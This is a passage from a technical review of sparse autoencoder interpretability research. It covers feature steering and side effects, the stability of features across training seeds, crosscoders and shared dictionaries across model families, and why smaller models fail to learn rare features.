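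Kendall's rank coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across all 90 SAEs, the coefficient between the rankings by label quality and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that in a pair of SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

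The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs. The coefficient was 0.54 with about 50 features active per token and −0.22 with about 520, though the second figure is consistent with zero. The coefficient also varied between models, from 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 for Qwen2.5 3B. Each figure is based on 15 or 30 SAEs, so the differences may be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect instead of their labels. They strengthened each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Features that caused large changes steered the model 53% better on average than those chosen by the best earlier method. Among the features that caused large changes, labels were no longer linked to steering, with a coefficient of about zero.

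Jørgensen and Hansen found that features matching human tags steered unusually well, even without a filter for their effect on output. Their result and that of Wang and colleagues seem to conflict, but could both be true because Wang and colleagues compared whole dictionaries. A dictionary with better labels may be no better for steering than another, even if the features with the clearest meanings in each steer better than the rest. A good label is only a weak reason to expect a feature to affect output, so anyone choosing features to transfer should probably check their effects directly.

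### Predicting side effects

A feature can produce the intended behaviour but also disturb other things. In June 2026, Duan used 300 features from each of four models to test whether researchers could predict this.

Duan defined two measures. *Stability* is how consistently a feature pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction from one passage to another. If the change in scores on passage i is Δᵢ and the average change is Δ̄, then

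stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

*Collateral* is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the scores. A good steering feature has high stability and low collateral.

Duan then tried to predict both from statistics that don't require steering, such as how closely other features' directions crowd around a feature's own, and how strongly that direction bears on the output scores. Features that looked clean on these statistics were compared with features that looked messy, on new passages:

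| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predictions held for both measures in GPT-2 small. In Pythia only the difference in stability was statistically significant, and in Gemma and Llama only the difference in collateral was. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

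The best single predictor also changed from model to model. Crowding was best in GPT-2 small, for example, while the direct effect on output scores was the best predictor of collateral in Llama. A researcher who learned which features steer cleanly in one model would therefore have to repeat the work for the next. Size isn't necessarily the cause, because the four models also differ in family and type of SAE.

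The low stability in Gemma and Llama means that a feature's effect depends heavily on the passage, which could make steering unreliable. But Duan added each direction at a strength of only 1, at the last token, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used strengths of at least 100 on Gemma 2 9B. Stronger steering might have more consistent effects, or it might just be more destructive.

### Features for reasoning

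Transferring features would be most valuable for reasoning, but that is also where the tests can most easily give misleading results. Reasoning models often write phrases like "wait" and "let me check" as they work through a problem. A feature that is active on this text might respond to the act of checking, or only to the word "wait". Because the two nearly always occur together, top examples and label scores can't show which one the feature responds to.

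A feature that is active on the word "wait" may represent checking in the model's reasoning, or it may only detect the word. To find out which, a researcher can put "wait" into a passage with no reasoning, such as instructions for catching a bus, and can rewrite a piece of reasoning without any of the usual phrases. A feature for checking should be active on the rewritten reasoning but not the bus instructions, while a word detector should be active on the bus instructions but not the rewritten reasoning.

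Steering has a similar problem. Suppose strengthening a feature makes a model write "wait" more often, which leads it to recheck its work and get more answers right. Adding "wait" to the text directly might help as much, so the test needs that as a baseline. If both work equally well, steering the feature has no benefit beyond what a user could get by typing the word.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), Cheng, Lu and colleagues used ablation instead. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. They trained one SAE on activations recorded while the model wrote out its reasoning and another on activations recorded while it had to answer directly. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 20 active per token by the end of training.

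Cheng and colleagues selected features by total activation, the sum of a feature's strengths over a set of tokens. The leading feature on written reasoning had a strength of 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model's reasoning is stable across difficulty levels. But the feature could equally represent something that all such text contains, like a common word or a point of style. A feature involved in working out the answer might vary more with the problem.

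Suppressing the three leading features by 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% while the model wrote its reasoning made it worse at formatting its mathematics and at putting its final answer in a box. Suppressing one of the three also made the model's output longer and more repetitive, with *more* remarks about its own thinking.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on overlapping representations. Their result shows that these features affect the model's output. However, selecting for total activation favours features that are active on almost everything, and removing those might disrupt any kind of writing. Suppressing three equally active features with no apparent link to reasoning would help to show whether the effect is specific to reasoning features. A test of reasoning also needs to report how many answers are still correct, because badly formatted mathematics can still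 be right.

Turning down one of these features increased remarks about thinking, which suggests that the features don't simply control how much a model reflects. Steering with directions for whole categories of reasoning step, as other researchers have done with base models, may work better than steering with single features.

### Whether SAEs are needed to read a model

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that view in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. Cammarata had helped establish it, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* recounts, and in 2023 led an OpenAI project that tried to label neurons automatically.

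The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B in which the positive and negative sides of a neuron, called poles, are counted separately. According to the results quoted in the newsletter thezvi, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The researchers' standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, apparently because the network had packed two unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New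 AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine unrelated concepts in one neuron.

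Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and still considers several of its examples polysemantic. This is the most important objection, because the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single meaning. A neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" has one meaning if its training history counts, but two if a researcher wants to predict what strengthening it will do. Nanda also doubts that explaining some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete account of it.

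The reported progress is also less dramatic than it looks because, as thezvi points out, the old and new figures don't measure the same thing. In 2023, Cammarata's project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, with a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in feedforward blocks are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and used them to trace how a model arrives at its output. This removes one advantage of SAEs, although the few neurons involved in a computation can still be uninterpretable. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats polysemantic neurons as widespread, and uses several AI agents to describe the separate meanings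 of each one.

Dean Ball, who is hopeful about the essay, acknowledges in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (Hyperdimensional) that Cammarata may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means. The tests for SAE features also apply to neurons. "V shapes" is a good label because we can test it by checking, for example, that the neuron responds to pool tables and not to snail shells. If labels for a random sample of neurons predicted activity on new text this well, and ablating and steering those neurons had the effects the labels suggest, the case for reading models without SAEs would be strong.

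Readable neurons would let researchers compare two models without training a dictionary for each, which would avoid dead features and gaps due to absorption. But they would not make a small model's neurons match a large one's. Cammarata thinks bigger models learn narrower neurons, so one neuron in a small model might correspond to several in a large one. The estimates of 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B fit this idea, but the models are also years apart in design and training, and the first figure is a percentage of neurons while the second is a percentage of poles.

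## Which features recur across training runs and models

The case for transferring features starts from the claim that models of different sizes learn many of the same features. Researchers test this by comparing the dictionaries of features that SAEs learn from each model. But a dictionary depends on the SAE as well as the model, so a useful baseline is how well two dictionaries agree when both SAEs are trained on the same model.

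A number called the *seed* determines the random weights an SAE starts from. Two SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order can learn different features if their seeds differ. This limits any comparison between models, because a feature that seems to be missing from a small model might also be missing from a second SAE trained on the large one.

### Matching two dictionaries

SAEs list their features in no particular order, so researchers comparing two SAEs have to match up their features. If both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare the feature directions by cosine similarity, as Bussmann and Leask did for SAEs of different sizes.

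The simplest rule pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B, even if several features in A then have the same partner. *One-to-one assignment* gives every feature its own partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. Suppose the similarities are:

| | Mountains (B) | Switzerland (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains (A) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Matterhorn (A) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

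The simplest rule matches each feature in A to the most similar feature in B, which pairs both features in A with "mountains". One-to-one assignment uses each feature once and maximises total similarity. It pairs "Matterhorn" with "Switzerland" (0.6) and the other feature in A with "mountains" (0.9), because their total of 1.5 is higher than the 1.1 from the opposite pairing (0.8 + 0.3).

The last step is to reject any pair that scores below a threshold, usually 0.7. "Matterhorn" therefore has a match under the simplest rule but not under one-to-one assignment. The choice of rule makes little difference in real dictionaries.

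Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. In 768 dimensions, two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. But the directions are far from identical, since about half the squared length of each is at right angles to the other.

### Two seeds, one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a strict version of this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched features one-to-one twice, first using the encoder rows and then the decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

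Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on a feedforward block of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. This doesn't show that larger models have less stable features, because the Llama SAEs were also larger, and larger SAEs trained on the same model shared a smaller fraction of their features.

Adding SAEs trained from different seeds only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each one still had no match in any of the other eight.

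Some of the unmatched features seem meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that would appear in another training run.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned more similar features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Longer training increased this similarity, while allowing more active features per token reduced it.

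### More training data

If longer training helps, the disagreement might just mean that the SAEs haven't seen enough data. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose, along with a weaker one that requires the encoder and decoder to agree on a partner, however dissimilar the partner is. For Gemma 2 2B, the percentages of features that passed were:

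| Activations | TopK-type SAE, weak test | TopK-type SAE, strict test | ReLU SAE, weak test | ReLU SAE, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 | 85.3 | 47.3 |

The weak test can accept pairs of unrelated features. For example, one feature in a 5-million SAE responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

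At 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2.2% of the TopK-type features passed the strict test. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with largely different features, so good reconstruction is not evidence that a dictionary is reproducible.

The study varied the amount of data, not the seed, and may also have kept the starting weights fixed. In two of its three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, SAEs trained with different seeds would probably agree less than the table suggests.

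In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens. As the training data increased, the share of features that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

### Unstable features, stable subspaces

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

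reappearance rate = number of other runs with a match ÷ 95

where a match was any feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7. The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features were *stable*, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

The agreement here is much better than Paulo and Belrose found for Llama. The smaller dictionary probably explains part of the difference, and the easier test, which ignores the encoder, may also contribute.

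Removing random sets of unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing random sets of stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. They used the larger number because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, so many unstable features seem to detect fragments of spelling.

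The unstable features still reflected some real structure, however. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which lies in a plane. One SAE might cover that plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another with the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. The closest pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no feature would have a match, even though both SAEs covered the same plane.

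Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on combinations of 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run occupied a region of activation space that described other runs' unstable features nearly as well. This region was far bigger than a plane, taking up 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by the study's measure, compared with 80–81% for the stable features. This makes it plausible that many unstable features are different divisions of the same region, but doesn't establish it for any particular feature.

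Measuring stability can also reveal meaningless dictionaries that label scores miss. In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

### The core of 197 features

One response to unstable dictionaries is to keep only the features that last. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 features. They began with an existing SAE and repeated the following cycle seven times:

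1. Estimate each feature's effect on next-token prediction by multiplying its strength by the sensitivity of the model's loss to its direction.
2. Keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total effect, considering only the current core and the most general part of the dictionary.
3. Train a new SAE in which the encoder rows of these features stay fixed and everything else starts again from random weights.

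The last two cycles shared 197 features, about 0.3% of the dictionary. Each new SAE received the encoder rows of the previous core and couldn't change them, so the runs weren't independent, and the overlap isn't evidence that independent runs keep finding the same features.

The experiment shows that the 197 encoder rows remain useful when the rest of the SAE is retrained. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling gave another SAE the same number of random rows, and training drove the activity of those rows towards zero. To show that the 197 features recur, someone would have to train SAEs from scratch and look for them.

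### What "the same feature" means

Calling two features "the same" doesn't mean much without saying which test they passed. They might have similar directions, be active on the same tokens, have the same label or change the output in the same way. A pair can pass one of these tests and fail another.

The feature overlap between two models is also hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two SAEs trained on one of those models. Suppose 25% of a small model's features have a match in a large model. If two SAEs trained on the large model share 90% of their features, the two models probably represent different things. If those SAEs share only 30%, most of the mismatch between the models could come from the SAEs.

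Seed dependence is a serious problem for listing the features that a small model lacks, but less so for steering. If two dictionaries span the same plane with different features, combining features from either one can produce any direction in that plane. Transferring a direction, or a small group of features, should therefore be more reliable than looking for one feature's exact counterpart.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned version

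A base model and its fine-tuned version are the easiest two models to compare. They are the same size and differ only in training. Their activations have the same length, so researchers can run the base model's SAE unchanged on the fine-tuned model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base version of Mistral 7B also works well on the chat version. The chat model has a loss of 1.70 when predicting ordinary text. Replacing its activations at one layer with the base SAE's reconstructions raises the loss to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base SAE explains less of the variance, 61% compared with 69%. These figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and which an SAE trained on the other model can't reconstruct.

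Individual features can also carry over when a model is fine-tuned. In a sample of 1,000 features, the correlation between a feature's activation strengths in Mistral 7B and in a version fine-tuned on mathematics averaged 0.96.

The original Gemma 2B is a counterexample. On a version fine-tuned to write Python, the same average was 0.39, and the base SAE's reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean activation. Fine-tuning had changed this model much more, with an average cosine of 0.67 between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text, compared with 0.96 for the Mistral pair. A check like this takes little computing power, so researchers can run it before they rely on an SAE trained on another model.

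### Pairing features across model sizes

Chen and colleagues use an affine map to compare feature directions across model sizes. An older approach first compares when the features are active, without considering their directions.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of models on the same 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. They matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This required both models to split text into the same tokens.

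They then dropped features that mostly responded to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs that had no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and features that shared a partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

Next, Lan and colleagues asked whether the paired features had a similar arrangement in the two models, using two measures:

- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distances between all the features within each model and correlates the two lists. It is high if features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.
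- *Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of dimensions that line up best between the models, and averages their correlations.

Two of the comparisons were between models of different sizes in the same family (Pythia 70M and 160M, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B). Others were between different generations of a family at about the same size. For middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the features at random. The RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, but random pairing gave only 0.0004.

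Groups of features about one subject were often similar across models too. For 24 emotion features in the two Pythia models, the SVCCA similarity score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. Country features were also similar across the Pythia models, but their similarity across two generations of Gemma 2B was not statistically significant.

The SVCCA score of 0.70 describes how well the feature pairs left after filtering align. Filtering had already removed most of the features, so the score does not mean that the models share 70% of them. Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat. The study is good evidence that some features in the small model have counterparts with a similar arrangement in the large one, but it doesn't establish how many.

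Features that were active on the same tokens did not always have a high SVCCA score. Some sets of feature pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 between their activation strengths but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

### Crosscoders

When researchers match features after training, arbitrary differences between the SAEs can affect the comparison. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single shared dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, partly to find differences between two models.

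For models A and B with activations x_A and x_B on the same text, a crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc,A x_A + W_enc,B x_B + b_enc)

It then rebuilds each model's activation from that list with a separate decoder:

x̂_A = W_dec,A f + b_dec,A

x̂_B = W_dec,B f + b_dec,B

The activations can have different lengths, because each model has its own matrices. Each feature i now has two directions, dᵢ,A and dᵢ,B, and training lowers

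‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

If a feature helps to reconstruct only model B, a direction in model A adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers can therefore use the lengths of the two directions to tell shared features from model-specific ones:

share of B = ‖dᵢ,B‖ ÷ (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

A share near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature. A share near 1 suggests that only B has it, and a share near 0 that only A does.

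Some features that appear to be new in a chat model can be products of the sparsity penalty, a problem Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Suppose a feature contributes 0.2 to a base model's activation and 0.6 to the chat model's, so that the chat model's true share is 0.75. With λ = 0.4, shrinkage from the penalty lowers each contribution by 0.2, leaving 0 and 0.4. The chat model's share is now 1, and the feature looks as if fine-tuning had created it.

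Features that appear exclusive to one model are also hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things.

A share near 0.5 has a different weakness. Both models' activations feed into the same list of strengths, so a feature could depend almost entirely on model A's activations and still help reconstruct B's. *fmxcoders* reports a similar problem in crosscoders that span several layers of one model. The lengths were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active. Likewise, a feature with an even share between two models may be one that only one of them could activate by itself.

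The same caution will apply when researchers use crosscoders to study distillation.

### One dictionary for four model families

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (September 2026) described a shared dictionary that works with one model at a time. They trained it on base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, all with around 1 billion parameters, so the study varied the family and kept the size roughly constant.

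These models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first found stretches of text that end at a token boundary in all four. Each model m has its own encoder, which turns its activation into a list of strengths a_m. The features that stay active are the ones with the highest totals in

Σ a_m ÷ ‖a_m‖

Dividing by the length of each list stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of active features. In half of the training steps, though, one randomly chosen model determines which features are active for all four models, which prepares the encoders to work alone.

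Each model's strengths then have to reconstruct the activations of the other three models as well as its own. This ties feature 500 in one model to feature 500 in the others. The shared dictionary explained nearly as much of the variance as a separate SAE for each model, and much more than a crosscoder:

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
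| SharedSAE, one model at a time | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 |

When the four encoders each independently selected 128 features for the same piece of text, about 59 of the features were selected by all four. The median correlation between a feature's strengths in two models was 0.785, which is 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched after training.

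Ognev and colleagues measured each feature's importance in a model as its fraction of that model's total feature strength. By this measure, most features were about equally important in all four models. The decoder-norm share would not be useful here because SharedSAE keeps all its decoder directions at the same length.

Training produces some of this agreement directly, because it rewards the encoders for making the same choices and for producing strengths that suit the other models. A better test is to add a model after fixing the shared features and their labels. The researchers left out each of the four models in turn, trained on the other three and then added the fourth. The shared features explained 97–98% as much of the added model's variance as its own SAE did.

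The newly added model still has its own encoder and decoder, and learns to activate the same features as the existing models. The result is therefore strong evidence that the four models represent much of the same information about a text, but weaker evidence that autoencoders trained separately on each model would divide that information into the same features.

The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B was also added to the dictionary with no loss compared with its own SAE, another case of features carrying over from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Two newer models with about 2 billion parameters were added successfully too, but the range of sizes is too narrow to show much about the effect of model size.

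Feature labels transferred between models better than the features' effects on output did. How well a label described a feature in one model was a good predictor of how well it did so in another, with correlations above 0.9 for most measures. The score for how strongly a feature influences the output had an average correlation between models of only 0.48. Steering with some shared features pushed all four models towards the same concept, but features that detect particular tokens steered none of them. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models use shared features in only partly the same way. A small model could therefore share a correctly labelled feature with a large model but use it differently.

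### A universal activation interface

SharedSAE fits the features and the connections between models at the same time. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026), Kim, Mun and Han separated the two steps. They first trained a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, with one translator into it and another out of it for each model. They trained the translators to preserve each model's activations and to place different models' activations on the same text close together.

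They then trained one ordinary TopK SAE in the shared space, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time. To compare two models on the same text, they used the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = features active in both models ÷ features active in either

The average overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of the four models used in training. This means that each pair shared about 24 of the 32 active features on average, whereas chance would give an overlap of about 0.001. Kim and colleagues later added OLMo 2 7B without changing the SAE, and its overlap with each of the four was 0.60 to 0.61.

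These figures apply only to models that are already easy to align. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map from each candidate model to Llama 3.2 3B could pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. They kept models that succeeded more than half the time. The models they kept succeeded at least 90% of the time, and the rejected ones at most 5%. The training also brings activations on the same text together, which makes a high overlap more likely.

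The five models range from 1.7 to 7.3 billion parameters. The overlap is about the same for every pair, which is mildly encouraging for transfer between sizes. But each model comes from a different family, and only some have had post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of family and training.

The largest model, OLMo 2 7B, also fits the shared space least well. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the space has. Translating them into the space and back recovered only 73% of their variance, compared with at least 97% for the other models. The overlap therefore describes only the part of OLMo that fits in the space, and features that only a larger model has could easily be in the rest.

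Kim and colleagues also connected ten more models with 1.24 to 14.8 billion parameters, including several sizes of Qwen3 and Falcon3. For each one, they could use the shared space to identify the text the model had just read at least 99.9% of the time. This test covers a wider range of sizes, but it is much easier to pass than one that requires the same features to be active on the same text.

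## Which features small models lack, and why

Two models can share most of the features active on ordinary text but differ in the rare ones, and this difference may be why the larger model is better. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of what small models fail to learn. The study didn't use sparse autoencoders, and it defines a "feature" as any direction that a task depends on, whether or not an SAE would find it.

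### Why more data may not be enough

A small model might lag behind a large one only because it learns more slowly. Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, suggest that there is more to it. A common one gives the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, which is larger for smaller models.

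Suppose a large model's size term is 0.2 and its limited data adds 0.15, putting its loss 0.35 above the minimum. With enough data, a small model with a size term of 0.3 would reach a lower loss, but a smaller one with a size term of 0.5 never would.

Huang and colleagues use this argument as motivation, not proof, because the power law may break down if training continues long enough. The argument also concerns average loss, which doesn't show what the small model lacks. The small model could be slightly worse at everything, or it could match the large one at most things and fail at a few.

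### Features in order of utility

To find out which features small models lack, the researchers built an artificial problem that they could solve exactly. A network receives 1,024 random numbers and has to perform one of 32 tasks on them. It compresses the input to N numbers, where N is the network's *width*, and a separate decoder for each task then computes the answer. Each task depends on its own set of directions in the input, all at right angles to those of the other tasks. Because the network is linear, N numbers can hold at most N features, whereas a real model can hold more through superposition.

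Each feature has a strength, which is the error that dropping it would add on its task. Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest *utility*:

utility = task frequency × feature strength

A network that can keep only N features has the lowest average loss when it keeps the N with the highest utility, which is a feature's strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. Dropping a feature causes errors only on examples of its own task, so it adds that feature's utility to the average loss, and these losses add up. Storing a blend of two features in one number doesn't help, because it reduces the loss by only a weighted average of their utilities.

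Suppose there are two tasks, a common one that makes up 90% of the examples and a rare one that makes up the other 10%:

| Feature | Frequency | Strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Common task, second | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Rare task, first | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Common task, third | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.099 |
| Rare task, second | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

A network of width 2 keeps two features of the common task and none of the rare task. At width 3 it also keeps the rare task's first feature, which reduces the average loss slightly more than the common task's third feature would. The average loss falls by only 0.1, from 0.224 to 0.124, but the error on the rare task falls from 1.25 to 0.25. A small difference in average loss between two models can therefore hide a large difference in one ability.

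Small models are also less likely to learn the features for complicated tasks. If a task depends on many weak features, each has low utility even when the task is fairly common. In one set of runs, Huang and colleagues varied the number of features that made up 90% of a task's signal from 2 to 12. As networks got wider, they picked up features in order of utility, and frequency alone no longer predicted the order.

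The trained networks matched the theory closely. In the simplest version, where every task has a single feature, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. Training for 1 million steps instead of 100,000 didn't help with the remaining tasks, where the error stayed about as high as if the network had always guessed the average answer.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

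The theorem describes the best network of a given width, but not how training finds it. Some tasks made up as little as 0.25% of the examples, so a network of any width had to retain what it learned from one example of such a task until the next one appeared.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single neuron that can point towards a common task's direction, a rare task's direction or somewhere in between. A rare example turns it slightly towards the rare direction, by a small angle θ. Each common example then turns it part of the way back. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each update, the angle that remains after G common examples is roughly

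θ × e^(−2ηG)

If η is 0.01, about 82% of the angle remains after 10 common examples and 14% after 100. With two neurons, each can settle on a different task, and the problem goes away.

Wide networks avoid most of this overwriting because they have room to learn the common tasks almost perfectly. Training changes a network's weights only when there is error left to correct, and Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the updates from common tasks:

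size of update ≤ 2 × √(largest common-task utility × remaining common-task error)

As a network's error on the common task approaches zero, so do the weight updates from common examples, and the network retains what it has learned about the rare task. A narrow network always has some common-task error left, so the common examples keep changing the weights that the rare task needs.

If this is right, the timing of rare examples should matter as well as their number. To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more. The narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while the wide ones kept enough to build on. A shortage of rare examples can't by itself explain the harm from longer gaps, because every schedule supplied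 the same number.

### The OLMo experiments

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes from scratch, using the design of OLMo, a family of open models. The models had about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. All but the smallest had 16 layers, so they differed mainly in width, with hidden sizes from 192 to 4,096. The training data was up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text.

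It is hard to count how often a natural task occurs in that much text, because the same task can appear in many forms. The researchers therefore invented two tasks and inserted them at controlled rates. They assigned hidden values from 0 to 99 to 100 random tokens, and wrote each example as three tokens:

- In the *comparison task*, the third token indicates whether the first has a lower value than the second. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" means that it does.
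- In *modular addition*, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half for testing. Memorising the training pairs doesn't help with the test pairs, so a model has to work out the hidden values.

Task examples appeared in the training data at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were rarer, and they did better on both the training and test pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models generalised to the test pairs, and only at the higher rates.

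With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models with the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the comparison task, whatever their size. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. In this experiment, then, size mostly affected how fast models learned the task when it was fairly common, and affected whether they learned it well only when it was rare.

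The gap between examples mattered here too. Models that saw 100 examples every 100 batches ended with a higher task loss than models that saw one example in every batch.

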